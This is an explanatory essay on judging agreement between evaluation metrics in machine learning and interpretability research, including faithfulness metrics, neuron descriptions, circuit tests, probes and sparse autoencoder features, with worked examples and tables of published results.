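| Choosing the safest of 20 models | average B score of 1.1 out of a possible 1.9 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| Shortlisting five of 20 models to test on B | average B score of 1.7 out of a possible 1.9 | 1.4 to 1.8 |

The last column covers the 95% confidence interval for the team's correlation. Shortlisting is the safest use, because even a correlation of 0.21 would give a better result than the 1.2 expected from a random shortlist. The evidence is much too imprecise to support choosing a single model.

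A team could still make its score look good by listing only favorable uses. But it has less room to do so than if it picked its own threshold, because readers can repeat the calculation for other uses from the correlation, its interval and the number of models.

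## Whether low agreement means a metric has failed

All five ways of judging an agreement score assume that the two measurements should agree. They do need to agree if a developer wants to replace one with the other. But two metrics with the same name can measure different things, and then a low correlation doesn't mean either has failed.

Metrics for faithfulness are a good test case because researchers have proposed so many. Most of them evaluate explanations that score each part of an input, such as each word, for its influence on the model's output. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example in which four methods explain why a classifier judged a film review positive. One metric ranked LIME last and a method called word omission first, and another did the reverse. The other two methods kept the same places,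 second and third, in both rankings, so the rankings correlate at −0.80.

### Outliers among faithfulness metrics

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, looked for disagreement on a larger scale. They applied 13 explanation methods to four models that classify documents, label the entries on forms and receipts, or answer questions about a page. They scored the explanations on nine faithfulness metrics and calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of metrics:

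| Metric | Agreement with the other faithfulness metrics |
|---|---|
| AOPC, ABPC, faithfulness estimate, faithfulness correlation, sufficiency | strong with one another |
| Sensitivity-N | moderate, about 0.50 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | weak, and only with faithfulness estimate |
| Infidelity, monotonicity | none |

Saifullah and colleagues also found infidelity and monotonicity unreliable and consider both unsuitable for this setting. Monotonicity gives an explanation a score of 1 if the model's output changes steadily in one direction as parts of the input change in order of importance, and 0 otherwise. A little noise is enough to break the pattern, so most explanations scored 0. Infidelity gave nearly the same score to every method except the two based on attention.

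The evidence against the two metrics is that they barely distinguish one method from another, which would also explain why they don't correlate with anything. Their low correlations alone wouldn't have been enough evidence. Monotonicity correlation also agreed with almost nothing, but it did separate the methods, so its low agreement doesn't show that it is broken.

Saifullah and colleagues themselves excuse another outlier, effective complexity. It had little or no correlation with their three other metrics for how complicated an explanation is, which agreed moderately with one another (0.54 to 0.66). They expected this because effective complexity depends on how the model responds to altered inputs, while the other three use only the explanation.

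Strong agreement within the main group of faithfulness metrics is also weaker evidence than it looks. These metrics all replace parts of the input with the same neutral values and measure the effect on the output. If the neutral values confuse the model, all the metrics will be wrong, although the researchers chose the values that disturbed the models least. Occlusion, the method they found most faithful overall, also replaces parts of the input, which may give it an advantage on these metrics.

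### Eight definitions of a faithful explanation

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness metrics often disagree because "faithful" is incompletely specified. To show this, they rewrite eight metrics as versions of one formula:

faithfulness of e = 𝒜 [ℓ(ω; s)], with comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation and s is the model's score for the output, such as its probability. The metric's designer chooses ν, which determines which altered inputs to compare with the original; ℓ, which rates the model's response to each one; and 𝒜, which combines the ratings. Faithfulness correlation combines them with a correlation, and the other seven metrics average them.

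| Metric | Change to the input | Best result for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | specified perturbations, often random | it predicts each change in the score |
| Faithfulness correlation | replace random sets of parts | the score falls more when the set's total importance is higher |
| Comprehensiveness | delete the selected parts | the score falls |
| AOPC | replace the most important parts, a few more each time | the score falls quickly |
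| PGI | add noise to the most important parts | the score changes |
| Sufficiency | keep only the selected parts | the score stays high |
| Insertion AUC | restore the most important parts to a blurred copy | the score recovers quickly |
| PGU | add noise to all but the most important parts | the score stays the same |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree when both are right, because sufficiency tests whether the words an explanation selects are enough to produce the model's output, while comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on them. Suppose a filter flags any message that mentions a weapon, and a message contains the words "rifle" and "pistol". An explanation that selects only "rifle" scores perfectly on sufficiency, because the filter would flag that word alone. It scores zero on comprehensiveness, because the filter still flags the message without "rifle". If another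 filter flags only messages containing both "buy" and "rifle", then for a message with both words, selecting only "rifle" scores perfectly on comprehensiveness and fails on sufficiency.

The metrics can even rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four inputs and a score of 20 when all four are present:

| Inputs the explanation selects | Score with only those inputs | Score without them | Infidelity (lower is better) |
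|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 25.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 28 |

Inputs 2 and 3 are best on sufficiency because keeping only those two gives the highest score. Inputs 3 and 4 are best on comprehensiveness because removing them lowers the score most. The explanation that selects inputs 1 and 2 is best on infidelity because its importance values exactly match the effect of removing each input separately. These figures contain no noise, so collecting more data wouldn't make the metrics agree more.

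Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on what people will use the explanation for. Their main example is credit. US lenders that refuse an application must state their principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing those reasons. The method takes the difference in risk score between the applicant and an approved profile and divides it among the factors responsible.

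Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points evenly between the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. The notice is defensible as an account of how much each factor contributed, but it's a poor guide for an applicant who wants to find an error or improve the application.

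The argument explains why good metrics can disagree, but it doesn't show that any particular metric is good. Bad metrics can also fit the formula. For example, comprehensiveness with its sign reversed would reward explanations for selecting irrelevant words, yet it meets all the formal conditions that Shanklin and colleagues set. A metric with a sensible definition can also fail in practice. Infidelity, one of the eight metrics, barely distinguished between methods in *DocXEval*.

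### Metrics that fail on known answers

Other researchers argue that some metrics are worse than others. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) first specify that a description of a neuron should tell people which inputs activate it strongly and which don't. They can then check whether a metric gives the right description the best score.

In their example, a neuron responds to pets, and the researchers have pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They define recall as the share of activating pictures that fit the description. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

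| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU identifies "pet" as the best description.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 metrics. In the first, they randomly dropped half of the inputs that fit a correct description, to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the second, they randomly added about as many wrong inputs as there were right ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. Only Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC passed, and F1 and AUPRC also combine precision and recall.

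Pearson correlation failed when calculated on a mixture of highly activating and random inputs, which automatic interpretability scores often use. Suppose a neuron is active on one input in 1,000, and a description wrongly covers another one in 1,000. A sample of 25 random inputs has only about a 2.5% chance of including one that the description gets wrong, so it will usually get the same score as a correct description.

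The researchers also tested the metrics on neurons with a known function, such as those in a classifier's final layer. They measured how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale from about 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Pearson correlation scored 0.88 on ordinary samples and 0.66 on the mixture. Spearman correlation scored only 0.09. Most inputs don't activate the neuron or fit the description, and Spearman's ranking depends heavily on the order of these inputs.

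Someone who only wants to know what a neuron's strongest inputs have in common could defend using recall. That defence doesn't work for the mixed sample, because people use it to estimate the full correlation with less computation, and it is less reliable for that purpose. The failures depend on the setting, though. In simulations of neurons that were active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall detected when a description was too broad. SAE features are usually active much less often.

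### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues proposed a general measure of a metric's quality called diagnosticity. It is the probability that the metric ranks explanation u above explanation v when u really is more faithful:

diagnosticity = P(metric ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

Since nobody knew exactly how faithful each explanation was, they paired explanations from established methods with random importance scores. If the random explanation is actually better in a small share of pairs, the estimate is wrong by no more than that share. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and model. These are the averages over three datasets for BERT and for a simpler network, a CNN:

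| Metric | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% |
| Monotonicity, scored as a correlation | 73% | 75% |
| Correlation between importance and output | 67% | 71% |
| Share of words to remove before the verdict changes | 68% | 64% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the verdict | 8% | 10% |

Removing one word seldom changes the verdict, so most pairs tie on the last metric, and a tie counts as a failure. The 8% therefore doesn't mean that the metric usually favours random explanations.

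Monotonicity does well here but failed in *DocXEval*, where it could only be 0 or 1. The failure may come from that binary scoring rather than from monotonicity itself, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both score near the top for diagnosticity, even though they can rank good explanations in opposite orders. Diagnosticity here measures whether a metric can tell a serious explanation from random numbers, which is much easier than choosing between two serious explanations. It can therefore identify a useless metric, but it can't resolve a disagreement between two useful ones.

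*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses a harder test than the random explanations. It edits a model's knowledge to make two versions, one that treats Berlin as the capital of France and one that treats London as the capital. Both should answer "no" to the same question, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only to the first version, although it reads equally well for both. The test works only if the edits changed the model's reasoning as intended.

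### Several properties and several methods

Researchers can't edit a known level of honesty into 20 commercial models. Psychologists have a similar problem, because they can't measure traits such as openness directly. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design, in which researchers measure several properties by several methods and compare all the correlations. Two measures of one property should correlate strongly even if they use different methods, and more strongly than measures of different properties, even ones that share a method.

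Suppose the team's two safety metrics both measure honesty. One uses an LLM judge to grade free answers and the other uses multiple-choice questions. The team then measures refusal of harmful requests in the same two ways. Here are two invented sets of results, both with the original correlation of 0.60:

| Pair of measures | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty by judge, honesty by multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.60 |
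| Refusal by judge, refusal by multiple choice | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Honesty and refusal, both by judge | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Honesty and refusal, both by multiple choice | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Honesty by judge, refusal by multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Refusal by judge, honesty by multiple choice | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Result 1 supports the claim that both metrics measure honesty. In Result 2, the judge's honesty scores correlate more strongly with its refusal scores than with the other measure of honesty, so the scores depend heavily on the method. The original correlation of 0.60 couldn't distinguish these situations on its own. Twenty models would still be too few to be confident, since the difference between 0.60 and 0.30 in Result 1 has a p-value of about 0.24, and the difference between 0.60 and 0.75 in Result 2 has a p-value of about 0.36.

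Desai and colleagues adapted the design to existing benchmarks, several of which measure both gender and racial bias. If the benchmarks measured two distinct biases, gender scores from two benchmarks should agree more closely than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. They found the opposite. But they don't treat weak correlations among safety benchmarks as proof of poor construction, because a concept such as bias may have several parts. They compare such a concept to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that don't have to correlate.

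Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, came closer to the full design. They had language models play particular people and measured six personality traits with a questionnaire, multiple-choice scenarios and free answers graded by an LLM judge. In 63% to 75% of tests, depending on the dataset, scores for the same trait agreed across methods better than scores for different traits agreed with each other. This is reasonable support for the measures, although 25% to 37% of the tests failed.

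The same model produced all three sets of answers, so a shared style could still inflate the agreement, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. For well-known characters and public figures, the questionnaire correlated at 0.80 with the scenarios and 0.71 with the free answers, but at only 0.62 with ratings from an online community. Some of that gap may exist because the ratings cover broader traits than the questionnaire.

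A similar limitation affects *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). Its multitrait-multimethod comparison uses two questionnaires, so the way a model tends to answer questionnaires could affect its scores on both. The study therefore also ran a better test, comparing questionnaire scores with people's ratings of 2,500 responses.

Low correlations between different properties mean little if measures of the same property don't agree either. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two tools that extract psychological profiles from text. Scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, about the same as scores for different traits. The paper takes the low correlation between different traits as a sign that neither tool confuses them, but two tools that produced random numbers would give the same pattern.

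### Evidence that separates the explanations

Low agreement can come from noise, a faulty metric or two different targets, and each predicts something different:

| Test | Noise | Faulty metric | Different targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat each metric on the same models | scores vary | scores may be stable | scores may be stable |
| Average many repetitions | agreement rises | agreement stays low | agreement stays low |
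| Use cases with known answers | errors vary between runs | one metric makes the same errors each time | each metric is right about its own target |
| Examine the cases where the metrics disagree | no clear pattern | they share something irrelevant, such as long answers | they are cases where the definitions differ |

Low agreement can have more than one cause at once. Testing the metrics on cases with known answers is the most useful way to tell a faulty metric from one that measures something different, provided the researchers first state what each metric is meant to measure. Otherwise they can excuse any error by saying the metric was measuring something else.

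Sometimes researchers can tell from the start that low agreement doesn't come from measuring different things. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those from HELM, an earlier project that had run some of the same benchmarks. The average correlation between the two projects was only 0.25 on four benchmarks, compared with 0.74 on the other ten. Since both projects used the same questions, the likely cause was a technical fault. The researchers traced it to the format of the models' answers and excluded those four benchmarks. The correlations are rough because the projects had only three models in common, but the formatting problem is itself good evidence of a fault.

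Noise alone may explain why the team's two safety metrics correlate at only 0.60, because the attainable maximum of 0.75 is well within the 95% interval around that figure. The team can check by averaging four runs of each metric. Assuming independent errors, the averages should correlate at about 0.92 if the metrics have the same target, or about 0.74 if their true values correlate at only 0.80. Twenty models would usually be enough to distinguish these two cases. If the result is near 0.74, the team should read the answers of the models on which the metrics disagree most.

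## What a passed threshold leaves unproved

High agreement can mislead as easily as low agreement. All five ways of setting a threshold define how high a score should be, but researchers disagree about whether reaching it is enough to establish the claim. Someone who relies on fixed labels can stop once the score counts as "strong". Researchers who use null baselines also ask what else could have produced the score, and they can rarely rule out every alternative with one baseline.

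### Several explanations with perfect scores

Interpretability researchers often explain a model's behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that they believe produces it. They test the circuit by switching off the rest of the network and checking whether the output stays the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network to show how several circuits can pass this test. The input is 0 or 1, two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. Either node alone is enough to make the output match the input, so a circuit through A passes the test and so does a circuit through B.

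Node A alone, node B alone, and the two together each reproduce every output of the network. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. Swapping the two nodes doesn't change the network, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

Researchers can separate the candidates by forcing a node to be 1 whatever the input:

| Circuit | No intervention | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
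|---|---|---|---|
| A only | always right | always right | wrong when the input is 0 |
| B only | always right | wrong when the input is 0 | always right |
| A and B | always right | always right | always right |

Forcing A to 1 makes the network always output 1. If B alone were responsible, the output would still equal the input. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both nodes.

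The right interventions are obvious here because the network has only two nodes. In a large network, some backup pathways may be active only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal them.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit trained networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched in two ways:

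- **Circuit first:** They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total.
- **Algorithm first:** They took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test a candidate, they copied those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

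No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

These totals overstate the disagreement. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and many differ only for combinations of values that never occur. For example, one neuron could be interpreted as "OR" or as "a copy of the first value", because the second value is never 1 when the first is 0. Treating such interpretations as the same still leaves six, so no single one can be called the explanation.

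There is less evidence from larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but they couldn't search the rest.

They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network. That is reasonable, but researchers have to test control separately from prediction. In the two-node network, a developer who chose A as the explanation because it predicted every output might delete A to remove the behaviour, but the outputs would stay the same.

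### Perfect scores for untrained models

Copying activations between runs is a stricter test than switching off parts of the network, but it can also be too easy to pass. Researchers score it by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of copies after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. To find where a large network stores the algorithm's variables, they train an alignment map, which rewrites the activations in new coordinates. The map is usually linear, much like a rotation.

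Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, if there are no limits on the map between them. The proof needs fairly mild assumptions, such as that different inputs always produce different activations. It shows only that such a map exists, and the map may be extremely overfitted.

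Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that couldn't do the task. The models read sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. The algorithm identified the recipient from the order of the names. With flexible non-linear maps, they reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. Linear maps came close to 100% only on fully trained models.

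A comparison with random networks would expose this problem. Changing the names in the test data also exposed it: when they differed from the names used to train the map, the non-linear map failed on the random model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. Requiring a linear map is another remedy, but it may miss a real mechanism if the network doesn't store the relevant information linearly. Testing on new names doesn't assume linear storage and takes little extra work, although Sutter and colleagues report it for only one model size and one task.

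### A chance level of 25% that should have been 50%

A score can also pass because researchers compared it with the wrong chance level. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a language model's activations contain information about an option it rejects. The model read the rules of a small maze and chose one of two paths. Sion then used a probe to predict which of two states continued the rejected path. The mazes came in pairs, and the correct answer for one was the wrong answer for the other.

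The original rule counted a pair as a success if the probe was right about both mazes. With two possible answers for each maze, chance seemed to be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. That is true only if the two answers are independent:

| Behaviour of a probe with no information | Right about a single maze | Right about both mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers each maze independently | 50% | 25% |
| Always gives both mazes the same answer | 50% | 0% |
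| Always gives the two mazes different answers | 50% | 50% |

When Sion simulated the last kind of probe, 100% of the simulations gave a significant result under the rule. Collecting more data would have made this worse, because even with 100 pairs, a success rate of 50% is almost six standard errors above 25%.

Sion changed the rule before collecting the next set of data. The new test compared accuracy on single mazes with 50% and treated each family of related mazes as one unit. Sion checked it on 5,000 simulated datasets with independent answers and 5,000 with opposite answers. The false positive rates were 2.46% and 2.24%, close to the intended 2.5%. In the main comparison on real activations, accuracy was 52.1% (p = 0.18), so the probe gave no clear evidence of information about the rejected path.

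LLM judges can have the same problem. Researchers often show a judge two answers in both orders and count a success only if it picks the better answer both times. A judge that guesses randomly succeeds 25% of the time, and one that always picks the first answer never succeeds. But if length is unrelated to quality, a judge that always picks the longer answer succeeds 50% of the time. Because random guessing isn't always the hardest baseline to beat, researchers need to simulate several kinds of bad judge.

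### Features that recur between training runs

Some metrics contain a cutoff of their own, which can decide the result before anyone applies a threshold. If SAEs reveal the features a model really uses, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights:

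1. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity between encoder weights.
2. They did the same with the decoder weights.
3. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. On the larger Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30%.

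A cosine similarity of 0.7 means that two directions are about 45 degrees apart. Other cutoffs would be defensible. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, and in a space of that size, the best match for a given direction among 32,768 random ones would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15. A cutoff of 0.3 would therefore be enough to show that a match is better than random, while a claim that two features are interchangeable might need 0.9.

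Paulo and Belrose plot the share of features that count as shared against the cutoff. A higher cutoff can only lower the share, but how much it does so depends on how the similarities are distributed. Here are two invented cases:

| Cutoff | 40% of similarities near 0.9, the rest near 0.2 | Similarities spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% shared | 50% shared |
| 0.7 | 40% shared | 30% shared |
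| 0.8 | 40% shared | 20% shared |

The real similarities form a high group and a low group, so a cutoff of 0.7 is less arbitrary than it would be if they were evenly spread. But features with the same partner both times average only 0.72 in similarity, so many of them must be near or below the cutoff. The 42% figure is best read together with that cutoff.

The share of features that SAEs have in common also depends on the kind of SAE. It was lower for larger SAEs and rose with longer training. Earlier studies, which used smaller SAEs of a different type, found that more than 90% of features were shared on GPT-2. The results support Paulo and Belrose's view that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of its true features, but they don't establish how often features recur in general.

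A good description doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur in another SAE. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of 0.10 and was described as responding to characters inside longer words.

### Reporting a range of cutoffs

Researchers can show how much a cutoff matters by reporting results for several. Suppose a team says that its two safety metrics, which correlate at 0.60, agree about which models are safest. With normally distributed scores, the agreement depends on how many models count as "safest":

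| Models counted as safest | Share of metric A's choices that B also chooses | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 70% | 50% |
| Top quarter | 54% | 25% |
| Top tenth | 39% | 10% |

As the group gets smaller, agreement falls from 70% to 39% but rises relative to chance, from 1.4 to 3.9 times the chance level. An author who reported only one row could make the agreement look better or worse.

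The drawback of reporting results at several cutoffs is that readers don't get a single verdict. Results at extreme cutoffs are also noisy in small samples, since a tenth of 20 models is only two. If a developer already knows that five models will go on to further testing, the result for five matters most and the others are a check on it.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

Researchers can also choose the cutoff, the baselines and the threshold before they see the results. Sion did this in an earlier experiment, in which a probe had to pick the right state from six candidates in both mazes of a pair. Guessing independently in each maze would succeed about 2.8% of the time. The plan required the probe to beat four baselines on a set of mazes that Sion would use only once.

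The probe succeeded on 2.0% of pairs. It did significantly better than the first baseline, which scored 0%, but far worse than another baseline, which used simple features of the text and the model's choice and scored 19.5%. Sion therefore reported that the probe had failed. Someone who chose the baseline after seeing the results could have reported a significant improvement for a probe that did no better than guessing.

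Because the plan was fixed, Sion wasn't allowed to change the probe, even though it had already done badly on the development data. Later analysis showed that the probe couldn't reliably identify even some states named in the prompt, so its failure was weak evidence about the model. By then, the test mazes could no longer be used for a fair test of a better probe.

Setting a threshold in advance also doesn't make it correct. If Sion had kept the 25% chance level, the plan would have committed the study to a faulty test. Before collecting the study's data, researchers can reduce both risks by simulating data with no signal and checking that the probe can detect something simple.

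### Saying which alternatives a test rules out

A team that reports a passed test can also state what the result rules out. In the two-node network example, someone who had only switched off nodes should report that A, B and the pair all fit the result, instead of choosing one.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements for circuits into separate tests:

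- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** once researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter. The test compares the effect of removing a connection with the effect of removing one from a randomly added path.

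They applied the tests to two circuits that people had built into models by hand and four that researchers had found in trained language models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-built circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern (induction) | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing code documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Naming the recipient in a sentence | fail | fail | fail |
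| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The failures show what each circuit lacks, but the passes are weaker evidence, because each test starts from the assumption that the circuit is good and rejects that assumption only if the data show otherwise. A small sample therefore makes passing easier. A circuit could also pass the equivalence test by being slightly better than the model on half the inputs and much worse on the rest.

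Shi and colleagues also propose a more flexible test of whether the circuit matches the model better than most random circuits do. Its difficulty depends on how researchers sample the random circuits, so they need to report that choice.

The requirements can also conflict. In the two-node network, removing A leaves the behaviour intact, so a circuit that accounts for all of the behaviour must include both nodes. But either node is then redundant, so the circuit isn't minimal. No circuit therefore meets all three requirements, even though we know exactly how the network works.

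Sion's study shows how an overlooked alternative explanation can undermine a good score. In one version of the task, a probe identified the state on the rejected path in both mazes 68.8% of the time. But there were only two candidates, and the other one was on the chosen path. A simple control that identified the chosen state and picked the other was right 81.8% of the time, so the probe might have used only information about the path the model chose. Sion later ruled out that shortcut with pairs of mazes in which the chosen path stayed the same but the answer changed.

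Some of these checks take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty, and that several null baselines need at most one extra run of the model. Listing every explanation that fits is much harder, and Méloux and colleagues could attempt it only for tiny networks. For a large model, a researcher can name the alternatives tested but can't rule out others.

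### Exploratory work

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands because such work is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them. The exemption is sensible, since someone browsing SAE features for something unexpected can't fix a threshold for a claim nobody has thought of yet, and strict rules might discourage people from looking.

The exemption shouldn't extend to claims that come out of the search. After trying many probes on the same development data, Sion labelled the results exploratory and gave no verdict. Sion also decided against a final test on about 600 new families of mazes, because it would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the exploratory data. That left the question open, but readers can tell that the result is only a lead for further work.
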